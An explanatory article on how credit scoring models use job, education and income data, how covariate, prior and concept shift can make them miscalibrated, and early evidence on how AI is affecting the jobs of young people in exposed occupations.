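# Credit models trained on a labor market that AI is changing

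## How credit models use a borrower's job, education and income

A credit model is a statistical formula that estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these models to decide who gets a loan, how large it is and at what interest rate. Developers fit the formula to past borrowers whose repayment records are known, and lenders then apply it to new applicants. This method assumes that new borrowers will repay at similar rates to past borrowers with similar recorded characteristics.

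Lenders have long treated a professional job, years with the same employer, a degree and a steady salary as signs that a borrower will repay. Credit models use this information either directly, as inputs, or indirectly, through the effect of a salary on a person's borrowing record. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change which jobs are secure and what they pay. If it does, a model fitted to earlier borrowers could be wrong about later ones for some time before unpaid loans revealed the error. The extent of the error would depend on where job and income information enters the model, which differs a lot between kinds of model.

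### One application

Take an invented applicant, an accountant with six years at the same firm who asks a bank for a personal loan of $10,000. The bank has two sets of facts. The application form gives occupation, length of employment, income and housing. The credit report gives existing loans, balances, limits and past payments, which lenders pass on, usually every month, to credit bureaus (in the United States Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). A common way to combine the facts is logistic regression:

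log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

Here p is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower will default within a set period, often 12 months. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of default, and the logarithm is the natural one. Each x is a fact about the applicant expressed as a number, such as 1 for a professional occupation and 0 for any other. Developers estimate the coefficients, the b's, from data on past borrowers. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the values of the x's and b's.

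Suppose b0 is −2.9, five or more years with one employer adds −0.4, and the share of card limits in use has a coefficient of 1.2. The accountant uses 30% of the available limits, which adds 0.36. Without occupation, the sum is −2.94, which converts to a PD of 5.0%. If professional occupations have a coefficient of −0.5, the sum falls to −3.44 and the PD to 3.1%. This coefficient multiplies every professional's odds of default by about 0.61, but its effect in percentage points depends on the starting PD. For an applicant whose PD would otherwise be 20%, it lowers the PD to 13.2%.

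Many lenders rewrite the formula as a scorecard, a table of points that represent the odds of repayment. If the bank sets 20 points to halve the odds of default, the professional occupation is worth 14 points. If the bank then limits loans to applicants with a probability of default of at most 4%, the accountant gets the loan only because of the occupation. Other banks lend to both applicants and charge the riskier one more.

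Whether the accountant repays is recorded in the sample used to build the next version of the model. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the credit card manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes how these models are usually built. Its text dates from March 2007. Developers normally start with at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. For borrowers with strong credit, "bad" tends to mean a payment 90 days or more late, a write-off or an adverse public record. Rejected applicants have no repayment record with the bank, so developers make assumptions about how they would have performed, a step known as reject inference. Developers choose a small set of predictors from what may be hundreds of candidates, ideally ones whose relationship with repayment is stable over time. The FDIC's list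 of commonly used predictors includes occupation and time with the current employer.

### How old the lessons are

Developing a credit model is slow, partly because a lender has to wait out a performance window, the months between granting a loan and counting it as repaid or defaulted. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring, according to the FDIC. A developer who starts work in December 2026 with a 24-month window can only use loans made by December 2024. Building, testing and approval take more time, so a new model is already some years behind the labor market when it is first used.

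Mortgage scores lag much further behind. Most US lenders that sell ordinary mortgages sell them to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, and must use a credit score that these companies accept. *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that eligible loans can now carry either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0, a rival score from a company that the three bureaus created. In September 2026, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included the newer score. Its developers built it on 45 million credit files from 2014 to 2016, according to VantageScore (2017). The FICO version that the two companies required in 2020 was based on data from 1995 to 2000, according to VantageScore (2020), which competes with FICO and has an interest in making that claim. If these dates are right, neither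 score was built on data from the years of generative AI.

Replacing older credit scores is slow. The FHFA is targeting December 2027 for the first pilot loans using FICO's newer score, FICO 10T, and September 2028 for broad eligibility (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). By July 2026, VantageScore had already moved on to version 5.0 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*).

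A credit model trained on old data can still score borrowers well, because people who paid late in 1998 may have a lot in common with people who pay late in 2026. Finding out whether an old model still works requires measuring two different things.

### Ranking and calibration

Ranking power is how well a model places borrowers who will default below those who will repay. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. A useless model gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. The credit industry often prefers the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one. VantageScore reported a Gini of 73.1 out of 100 for version 4.0 on new mortgages, using people whose files weren't used to build the model. That corresponds to an AUC of about 87%. The Gini was 84.0 for mortgages already on a lender's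 books, presumably because existing borrowers have more of a record to go on.

Another common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the widest gap, across all scores, between the percentage of defaulters and the percentage of repayers with that score or lower. In a workshop example from the OCC (2006), the federal regulator of national banks, 56.8% of the defaulters but only 30.4% of the repayers had scores of 40 or below. This was the widest gap at any score, so the KS statistic was 26.5.

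It is harder to find out how well scores keep ranking borrowers over time, because score makers publish little. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) tested a widely used score on the Experian files of a million US households. Its AUC averaged about 85% but dropped notably in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. They also built a machine-learning model that used the same kind of credit report data to predict the same outcome (a debt 90 days late within eight quarters). To keep the delay realistic, they forecast the second quarter of 2008, for example, with a model trained on borrowers from the second quarter of 2006. The AUC of their model averaged about 91% and stayed stable through the crisis. So a two-year delay does not by itself ruin a ranking, at least when developers refit the model every quarter, which makers of general scores do not do.

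Calibration is how closely predicted default rates match actual ones. A credit score only ranks borrowers by risk. To turn a score into a probability of default (PD), the lender looks up how often borrowers with that score have defaulted, and this rate differs between banks and between years. In PYMNTS's *How Model Validation Helps Credit Scoring Evolve With The Times*, Sarah Davies of VantageScore explained that the default risk at any given score shifts as the economy, loan products and consumer behavior change. If every borrower's odds of default doubled, the scores would still rank borrowers equally well, but every PD would be too low.

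Since October 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have applied the same mortgage price grid to FICO scores and VantageScores. Before that, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before using the grid. Bolivar cites an executive at a large mortgage lender who has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A single grid makes sense only if the same number means about the same default risk on both scales.

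### Which models use a job

The general bureau scores do not use a borrower's job. According to myFICO's *What's not in my FICO® Scores*, FICO scores exclude salary, occupation, title, employer, date employed and employment history, along with anything else that is not in the credit report. This also excludes education, since a credit report may show a student loan but not a degree. Chase's *What are the factors that go into VantageScore®?* lists income, employment history, assets and the ratio of debt to income as things VantageScore leaves out. Davies's *Why Isn't Income Part of My Credit Score?* adds occupation, title and employer.

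US law seems to allow lenders to use such data in their own models, although Albanesi and Vamossy write in a footnote that the law forbids it. US law on credit discrimination requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down, and the federal consumer protection agency publishes model letters for doing so. In the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, the letter for lenders who use credit scoring includes "Type of occupation" among its sample reasons. A regulator would be unlikely to list a reason that was illegal to use. myFICO attributes the exclusion of race, religion, sex and marital status to US law, but says that lenders and other scores may consider salary and occupation.

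Lenders' application scorecards use job information explicitly. The FDIC lists length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income as typical inputs. It also gives education as an example of a possible scorecard question, with a college degree or a high school diploma as possible answers. The CFPB's general denial letter, which covers the factors lenders most commonly consider, has boxes for temporary or irregular employment, length of employment, and income too low for the amount requested. A bank may also include a credit bureau score as an input to its scorecard, or require the applicant to pass both separately.

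Mortgage lenders add a debt-to-income test, which divides the borrower's monthly debt payments by monthly income before tax. A household that earns $7,000 a month and owes $2,800 has a ratio of 40%. An accountant and an electrician with the same pay and debt payments get the same ratio, as long as the lender can verify their income and expects it to last. The lender doesn't recalculate the ratio later, even if the household's monthly income falls to $5,000 after a year and the ratio rises to 56%.

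A few lenders, by contrast, have looked for more information about work. The best known is Upstart, a US online lending platform whose models have used education and employment history alongside ordinary credit data. The idea is that a recent graduate with a good job is a better risk than their short credit file suggests. These models usually rely on machine learning, which can pick up combinations of facts that a scorecard would miss. *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), by the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, raised the question of whether this ability also makes the models more likely to perform worse when the data change.

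| Model or test | Job | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO and VantageScore | No | No | No |
| Lender's application scorecard | Often | Sometimes | Often |
| Mortgage debt-to-income test | Only as proof of income | No | Yes |
| Upstart and similar lenders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Income in a score without an income field

A change in the job market can hurt a bureau score, despite what the top row of the table might suggest, because a credit file is largely a record of what someone's income has allowed them to do. VantageScore attributed 41% of its version 4.0 score to payment history, 20% to the share of credit limits in use, and 20% to the age and mix of accounts. The rest came from new credit, balances and available credit.

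A steady salary helps with most of the factors in a credit score. It makes it easier to pay bills on time, which produces a clean payment history. It also helps borrowers get higher credit limits, since card issuers ask about income when they set them. Someone who owes $4,000 against limits of $20,000 is using 20% of their available credit, while someone with the same debt and limits of $8,000 is using 50% and gets a worse score. People who have avoided long periods of unemployment have also had less reason to close accounts or lose them, so their accounts tend to be older. Borrowers whose income has been stable therefore tend to score higher, even though the score does not include income.

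An undated FICO company post, *Does making a high salary automatically mean one is a good credit risk?*, seems to contradict this. It reports that default rates are about the same for people with low, medium and high incomes but differ greatly between people with low and high credit scores. The incomes are self-reported, and FICO sells the scores. Even if the comparison is accurate, it concerns only the level of income. People with high incomes tend to take on large debts, so a high income may offer little protection. Borrowers need their income to stay near what it was when they took on the debt, and the comparison doesn't show what happens when it falls.

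When a well-paid borrower's salary stops, their credit file changes only once their card balances climb or they miss a payment. Newer scores shorten this delay somewhat. VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T use trended data, which, as Once explains, track a borrower's balances over time instead of taking one snapshot. VantageScore claimed that such data improved predictive performance by nearly 20% among prime borrowers, those with good scores, a group that probably includes most well-paid professionals. If a borrower lives on savings or severance pay for six months, however, even trended data will show no sign of the lost income during that time.

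Researchers disagree about how much better statistics can help. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied credit reports for 50 million people and found that VantageScore 3.0 predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Training separate models for each group, including advanced machine-learning models, barely narrowed the gap. They traced about half of it to sparse or uninformative files and found signs that some of the rest is error no model could remove, such as when income is more exposed to the business cycle and the past is therefore a poor guide. Albanesi and Vamossy are more hopeful because their own model improved predictions most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since a better model can get more out of a thin file even if nothing in the file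 reveals a future layoff.

### Why lost income leads to default

A borrower's job, education and income would matter little if people defaulted mainly for other reasons. Economists long suspected that many mortgage borrowers did. A borrower who is "underwater", meaning the house is worth less than the loan, may be better off walking away even if they still have a job. Earlier estimates put these "strategic defaults" at 30% to 70% of defaults by underwater borrowers in the years around the Great Recession.

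*Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) estimated that negative equity alone caused 6% of defaults among borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. Mortgage records contain the borrower's income only at application, so earlier researchers used proxies such as the regional unemployment rate. Such rough measures make lost income look less important than it is. Ganong and Noel linked mortgage records to bank accounts for 3.2 million borrowers, using data from the JPMorgan Chase Institute, so they could track each borrower's income up to default, which they defined as three missed payments.

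The method uses defaulters whose houses were worth more than their loans to show what a default from lost income looks like. These people had no motive to walk away, so something must have gone wrong in their lives, and their incomes did drop sharply in the months before default. The method then compares underwater defaulters with this group and with underwater borrowers who kept paying. As an invented example, suppose monthly income falls by $1,000 among the above-water defaulters and not at all among the underwater borrowers who pay. If underwater defaulters also lost $1,000, none of their defaults were strategic, and if they lost nothing, all were. A loss of $940 would mean that 6% were strategic.

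In the real data, the two groups of defaulters were nearly indistinguishable. Ganong and Noel attribute 70% of defaults by underwater borrowers to a negative life event alone and 24% to a life event combined with negative equity. By these estimates, eliminating negative life events would prevent 94% of the defaults, while eliminating negative equity would prevent only 30%. Almost no defaults were strategic in any year from 2008 to 2015, and the pattern was similar whether default meant one missed payment or five.

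Life events include illness and divorce as well as layoffs, so the 94% figure doesn't show how many defaults began with a lost job. The study also covers only mortgages, and people may well stop paying a credit card sooner, or for smaller reasons, than they would risk their home. Ganong and Noel cite Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2018), who found that mortgage default among the unemployed depends strongly on how much cash they have, which means savings and benefits determine how long a borrower can keep paying after losing a job.

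This helps to explain what the accountant's −0.5 was measuring. The event that causes most defaults comes after the application, so no input can record it. An occupation is useful to the bank only because people in some occupations have lost their incomes less often, or recovered faster, than people in others. In rough form:

PD = (chance of losing income × default rate after a loss) + (chance of keeping income × default rate otherwise)

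If 30% of borrowers who lose their income default, and 2% of other borrowers do, a professional with a 4% chance of losing income has a PD of 3.1%, and someone with an 11% chance has a PD of about 5%. These are the accountant's two PDs from earlier, with and without the occupation. Longer job searches could also raise PDs, even without more layoffs. If the default rate after a loss of income rose from 30% to 50%, the professional's PD would rise to 3.9%. If the chance of losing income rose from 4% to 11% instead, every answer on the accountant's application form would stay the same, and the bank would go on lending as if 3.1% of such borrowers would default, when about 5% would.

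## Three ways a default model can stop matching its borrowers

If a model predicts that 3.1% of borrowers will default and 5% do, how the lender should repair it depends on what has changed. Let x stand for everything the lender records about an applicant and y for the outcome, default or repayment. P(x) is the mix of applicants, and P(y) is the overall default rate. A credit model estimates P(y|x), the default rate among applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

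Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using the same names for different problems and proposed standard definitions. In covariate shift, the mix of applicants, P(x), changes, but applicants with given characteristics default as often as before, so P(y|x) stays the same. In prior shift, the overall default rate, P(y), changes, but the characteristics of defaulters and of repayers don't. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so borrowers with the same recorded characteristics default at a different rate. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three to handle.

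### A lender with two groups of borrowers

Suppose a lender records only whether a borrower is an office professional or some other kind of worker, and has equal numbers of each. The default rate is 2% for professionals and 6% for the others, so it is 4% overall. The lender's model predicts both groups' rates correctly.

Suppose professionals fall to 30% of borrowers. The overall default rate rises to 4.8% (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6%), but each group defaults at the same rate as before, so every PD is still correct. This change in the mix of borrowers is called covariate shift. The lender loses more per loan on average, but if it prices loans by PD, its interest rates already allow for that.

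Suppose instead that the odds of default double for everyone, as they might in a recession. The two rates become about 3.9% and 11.3%. Professionals are still safer, so the model still ranks the two groups correctly, but every PD is now a little over half what it should be. This is prior shift, and a lender that knows how much the odds have changed can easily correct for it. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. In a logistic model, the correction adds the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to b0. On a scorecard where 20 points halve the odds, each score now corresponds to the odds of default that a score 20 points lower used to.

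Finally, concept shift would occur if professionals started to default at 7% while the others stayed at 6%. The model would still rate professionals as the safer group, which would now be wrong. The population stability index (PSI), which measures how far the applicant mix has moved, would be zero because the same kinds of people would be applying in the same proportions and giving the same answers.

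| Case | Professionals | Other workers | Overall | AUC of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2% | 6% | 4% | 63% |
| Mix moves to 30/70 | 2% | 6% | 4.8% | 59% |
| Odds of default double | 3.9% | 11.3% | 7.7% | 63% |
| Professionals rise to 7% | 7% | 6% | 6.5% | 48% |

An AUC of 48% is slightly worse than tossing a coin, but concept shift can be milder than this. If professionals' default rate rose only to 4%, they would still be the safer group, and the AUC would fall to 55%. A rise to 7% would take a very large shock. If 30% of professionals who lose their income default and 1% of the rest do, the share losing their income would have to rise from about 3% to about 21%.

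Prior shift overlaps with concept shift because it also changes P(y|x), as the professionals' rise from 2% to 3.9% shows. But under prior shift, the same multiplier of the odds describes the change for every borrower. Concept shift is the more useful name when no single multiplier describes the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also restrict prior shift to problems where the outcome causes the characteristics, as a disease causes symptoms. A default next year can't cause the occupation on this year's application form, so in credit, prior shift can at best approximate a bad year that affects all borrowers about equally.

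### When a weaker ranking is not the model's fault

The AUC in the table falls from 63% to 59% when the mix of borrowers changes, although the model is just as accurate as before. With fewer professionals, a randomly chosen defaulter and a randomly chosen repayer are more likely to come from the same group, where this model can't tell them apart. The KS statistic falls by 29%, from 26.0 to 18.4, which could easily trigger a formal review at a bank.

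Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes an order for investigating such a drop. Validators first check whether chance could explain it, then whether the bank's products or sales channels have changed, then whether the applicants have. They count only the unexplained part of the drop as evidence against the model. To test for a change in the mix, they reweight the old loans to match the new mix and recalculate the KS. In the two-group example, reweighting the old loans to 30/70 also gives a KS of 18.4, so the change in mix explains the whole drop. Wang, a model validator at Citigroup writing in a personal capacity, tested the method only on simulated data.

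Covariate shift is harmless here because the model has the exact default rate for both groups. A real model is fitted across many characteristics, and it may be badly wrong about combinations that few past borrowers had. If many more people with those combinations apply, its errors grow even though P(y|x) hasn't changed. Giving more weight to past borrowers who resemble the new applicants can help, provided there are enough such borrowers.

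### Real changes mix the three

The kind of shift a lender faces depends partly on what it records. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines a shift relative to a particular set of recorded features. If the lender in the example didn't ask about occupation, all its applicants would look alike. The move to a 30/70 mix would then raise the default rate of identical-looking applicants from 4% to 4.8%, which is a concept shift. So a bureau score that doesn't include occupation could become inaccurate after a change that a bank's own scorecard handles correctly because it does include it.

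*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that changes in P(y|x) are generally prevalent in tabular data, the rows and columns that credit models use, because important variables are missing. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had thought that simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) were rarer than the simple kinds, and considered them impossible to solve. For credit, they seem more convincing about the difficulty of these changes than about their rarity.

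*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Seru, Rajan and Vig, 2015) studies subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006, when lenders sold more and more of their loans to investors. Lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the borrower characteristics they reported to those investors. Among borrowers with similar reported characteristics, those who got loans became riskier in ways the reports didn't show. A default model fitted to the earlier period then predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. The lenders' behavior caused this shift, but a change in the job market could cause a similar one if it made some accountants' jobs much less secure than others' and the application form didn't distinguish between them.

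Once outcomes are known, analysts can estimate how much of a model's decline comes from each source. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does this by comparing the old and new relationships between borrowers' characteristics and default on the same mix of people, so any remaining difference must come from P(y|x). Its example is a model trained in West Virginia to predict employment and used in Maryland.

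The problem is harder before outcomes are known. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift. For the two-group lender, if the odds of default double while the mix of workers among defaulters and among repayers stays the same, the share of professionals slips from 50% to 49%, because there are more defaulters and most of them are other workers. A lender that sees only this slip could attribute it either to a slightly different mix of borrowers, which implies an overall default rate of 4.04%, or to a doubling of the odds, which implies 7.7%.

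### Which shift a changed job market produces

If employers hire fewer young people, fewer applicants will have a first salaried job. This is covariate shift as long as the young people who do get hired are as likely to repay as their predecessors were. But employers that hire fewer people can be choosier, which could make the people they hire safer borrowers, or they may offer less secure contracts, which could make them riskier.

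A general rise in unemployment comes closest to prior shift, but only if it raises everyone's odds of default by about the same factor. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy as an example of concept shift, and rising wages as an example of covariate shift. The wage example is debatable, because rising wages can also come with concept shift as defined above. If everyone's pay and living costs rise by 20%, a $60,000 salary buys less than it used to, and an applicant who earns that much may well default more often than one who earned the same before the rise.

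Lower pay after a layoff can produce either kind. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), about 49% of long-tenured workers who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones were earning at least as much as before, compared with about 62% in the survey two years earlier. The survey doesn't measure how many of these job losses were related to AI. When such a worker applies for a new loan, the application shows the lower salary, and the lender's applicant mix changes. If the worker already has a mortgage, the lender's record still shows the old salary, so borrowers with that recorded salary now default more often, which is concept shift.

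If job searches lengthen for everyone, default risk rises most for the borrowers most likely to lose their income. When the default rate after a loss of income rose from 30% to 50%, the professional's PD rose from 3.1% to 3.9%. The same change would raise the PD of a worker with an 11% chance of losing their income from 5.1% to 7.3%. The odds of default rise by about 27% for the professional and 47% for the other worker, so occupation predicts default better than before. If mainly professionals have trouble finding work, occupation predicts default less well.

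According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share of unemployed Americans who had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more rose from 25.2% in November 2025 to 29.1% in November 2026, before seasonal adjustment. But their number was about 1.9 million in both months. The share rose mainly because fewer people had recently become unemployed.

The clearest case of concept shift would be a degree that no longer protects income. Suppose graduates used to lose their jobs less often than other workers, and now lose them just as often. A scorecard that awards points for a degree would keep awarding them, even though a degree no longer lowers the risk of job loss.

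### Temporary and lasting changes

A lender also has to judge how long a change will last. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) measured the share of year-old Fannie Mae mortgages that fell at least 90 days behind in the next 24 months. This delinquency rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for loans made in 2007 and 0.4% for loans made in 2010. A lender that treated the 2007 delinquency rate as permanent would have turned away many good borrowers in 2010, although part of the improvement probably came from stricter lending standards.

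A credit card lender can correct a mistake fairly soon by cutting the limit or charging more for new purchases. A 30-year fixed-rate mortgage locks in the interest rate on the day of the loan. Suppose professionals normally default on their mortgages at 0.4% a year, and a change in the job market triples that to 1.2%. Ignoring compounding, about 4% would normally default over the first ten years. That total rises to 6.4% if the default rate returns to normal after three years because displaced professionals find comparable work, and to 12% if it stays at 1.2%.

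The lender has to set the interest rate before it knows which of these will happen, and for the first three years both produce the same defaults. Few mortgages last 30 years, since people move or refinance. That may reduce the lender's risk less than it seems to. Borrowers whose incomes have fallen will find it hard to qualify for a new loan, so those who stay are likely to include many of the riskiest.

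### Why more old data does not cure concept shift

Collecting more data reduces errors due to chance, but it does not correct an estimate that is precise and out of date. Suppose the two-group lender has 100,000 old loans to professionals, of which 2% defaulted, and 1,000 recent ones, of which 7% did. The margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points for the old rate and about 1.6 for the recent one. Pooling all the loans gives a default rate of 2.05%. The small recent sample is far closer to the current rate, and another million old loans would only pull the pooled estimate nearer to 2%.

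In *Time and the Value of Data* (2022), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the process that generates the data changes over time, an unlimited supply of old data can be worth less than a limited sample of current data, and adding old data can make a model less accurate. They measured the effect by training a next-word prediction model on Reddit posts, and found that 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text were worth as much as 50 megabytes of current text. There's no reason to expect loan records to lose value at the same rate, and they probably lose it in jumps.

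Old loans include past recessions, which recent ones may not, so discarding them loses useful data when a change turns out to be temporary. Recent loans are also hard to learn from, because most of their defaults haven't happened yet. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) studied both problems using Freddie Mac mortgages. For each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained models on the data available at year-end and predicted default rates for the six most recent vintages (a vintage is all the loans granted in one period, here a year).

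Models trained only on older loans with complete outcomes missed the actual default rate by 78% at the typical year-end from 2006 to 2012, and by 116% from 2013 to 2018. A prediction can be at most 100% too low, so the 116% error must involve predictions that were too high, presumably because the older loans by then included those from the crisis. Models that also used recent loans, and counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as good, gave predictions that were 66% too low in the first period and 59% too low in the second. Counting recent loans this way could also make a lender think its borrowers had become safer when their loans had only had less time to default.

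In the crisis years, the models trained on old loans ranked borrowers with an AUC of 73.5%, compared with 85.4% for models that had access to the eventual outcomes. In the later years, the scores were much closer, at 77.7% and 79.0%. So the crisis seems to have changed which borrowers defaulted as well as how many, while the later errors were mostly in calibration.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also found that an old model ranked borrowers less accurately than one that was regularly retrained. They used 1.35 million loans from LendingClub, a US online lender that published its loan records. A model trained on loans made before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 60.8% on loans from 2010 to 2018. Retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans raised this to 66.1%. Recalibrating the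 old model every year without retraining it left the AUC at 60.8%, because recalibration doesn't change the order of borrowers.

These results probably overstate what a real lender would gain from yearly retraining. LendingClub was small before 2010, so the frozen model was trained on fewer loans as well as older ones. The yearly retraining also seems to use the final outcomes of loans made only a year earlier, which a lender would not yet know for loans that run three or five years.

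### An audit that separates ranking from calibration

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result on LendingClub loans. Supervision drift is roughly what concept shift means here, and the audit is meant to distinguish it from a change in the overall default rate alone. The researchers trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans made in 2013, of which 15.6% defaulted, and tested them on 293,057 loans made in 2016, of which 23.3% defaulted. They fixed their tests and thresholds before interpreting any results.

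The old models still ranked loans by default risk about as well as before. Their AUCs on the 2016 loans ranged from 62% to 66%, slightly higher than on 2013 loans held out of training. Shoeibi and colleagues then trained new models on 2016 loans and compared old and new on the same held-out 2016 loans. The new models' AUCs were only 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher, below the audit's 2-point limit for a small gap. If the relationship between the recorded characteristics and default had changed a lot, retraining should have helped more.

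But the predictions were poorly calibrated. Across ten groups of borrowers ordered by predicted risk, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates was between 7.1 and 8.1 percentage points, about as large as the rise in the default rate. Adding one constant to every borrower's log odds, as one would for the doubled odds in the example, cut the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. That correction used the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender would not have known when it made the loans, so it helps diagnose the error afterward but could not have prevented it.

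This pattern looks like prior shift, but the audit could have missed a fair amount of concept shift. To find out how much, Shoeibi and colleagues artificially changed some of the 2016 outcomes, using a rule based on the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and FICO score. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the outcomes produced no clear signal, and changing 9.2% produced one for only one of the three kinds of model. In the two-group example, the rise in professionals' default rate from 2% to 7% changes the outcome for 2.5% of all borrowers. The comparison is loose, since the default rates and characteristics differ, but it suggests that a shift big enough to reverse the ranking of two occupations could go undetected in an audit like this one.

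Some of the rise in the default rate may not be real either. The dataset leaves out loans that were still open when it was compiled, and it doesn't record how long each loan was due to run. A loan that defaults can close within months, but one repaid on schedule stays open for years. If many of the 2016 loans were still open, defaults would make up too large a share of those in the dataset. This bias would be the opposite of the one in the Freddie Mac test, where young loans looked too safe. Shoeibi and colleagues could not determine how much of the increase from 15.6% to 23.3% came from this bias.

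## What AI has done to borrowers' jobs and repayment so far

AI has to change who has work or what the work pays before it can change who repays a loan. US payroll records show fewer young people in the jobs that AI could affect most, though economists disagree about the cause. US loan records show more missed payments than in 2021, but most of the increase has explanations other than AI.

### How researchers decide which jobs are exposed

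AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already doing. It is not a forecast of job loss, since workers who do half their tasks faster may become more valuable to their employer. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks of each occupation. They then judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, often weighted by the time each one takes.

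The most widely used index dates from 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rate the tasks. A task scores 1 if a general chatbot alone could save the time, 0.5 if the saving would require additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 if AI could not save it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) that no data can show whether 0.5 is right. The value is a choice about how much weight to give now to software that companies may not have built yet.

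Suppose an accountant spends 30% of the week on tasks that a chatbot could speed up, 50% on tasks that AI could speed up only if connected to clients' ledgers, and 20% on tasks that AI can't speed up. If the ledger tasks get half credit, the exposure score is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55. With no credit for them it would be 0.30, and with full credit 0.80. If "exposed" means a score above 0.5, the accountant is exposed only when the ledger tasks get half or full credit.

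Mouchel and colleagues repeated this for the whole US workforce, using both the 2023 index and one of their own. To build theirs, they gave seven newer language models recent news and research about AI, then had them rate each task. They then weighted the ratings to fit the tasks for which people use Claude, Anthropic's AI.

| Credit for tasks that need more than a chatbot | Exposed workers, 2023 index | Exposed workers, new index |
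|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (usual choice) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Under the 2023 index, the exposed share of workers ranges from about 4% to 57%, depending only on how much credit the ledger kind of task gets. Some occupations also score very differently on the two indices. At the usual credit of 0.5, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The order of occupations is more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two indices, although this drops to 0.54 if the ledger kind of task gets no credit. So a study that compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth is more reliable than a claim that a certain number of workers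 are exposed.

Other indices measure what people actually do with AI. These have the opposite weakness of undercounting use. For example, an index built on Claude's records misses a lawyer who uses specialized legal software. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had measurable Claude use.

In *AI and jobs*, a review of this research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that measures of AI exposure agree in rating well-paid jobs as more exposed. In the new index, 38.4% of workers in the best-paid fifth have exposed occupations, compared with 0.5% in the worst-paid fifth. The exposed occupations are largely the ones that earn points on a lender's scorecard. But the review notes that exposure measures capture only what is technically feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether employers adopt AI.

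### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed employment at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their data come from ADP, a payroll provider, and cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They matched job titles to occupations, ranked the occupations by the 2023 index and divided them into five groups.

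Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6% in the whole sample, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

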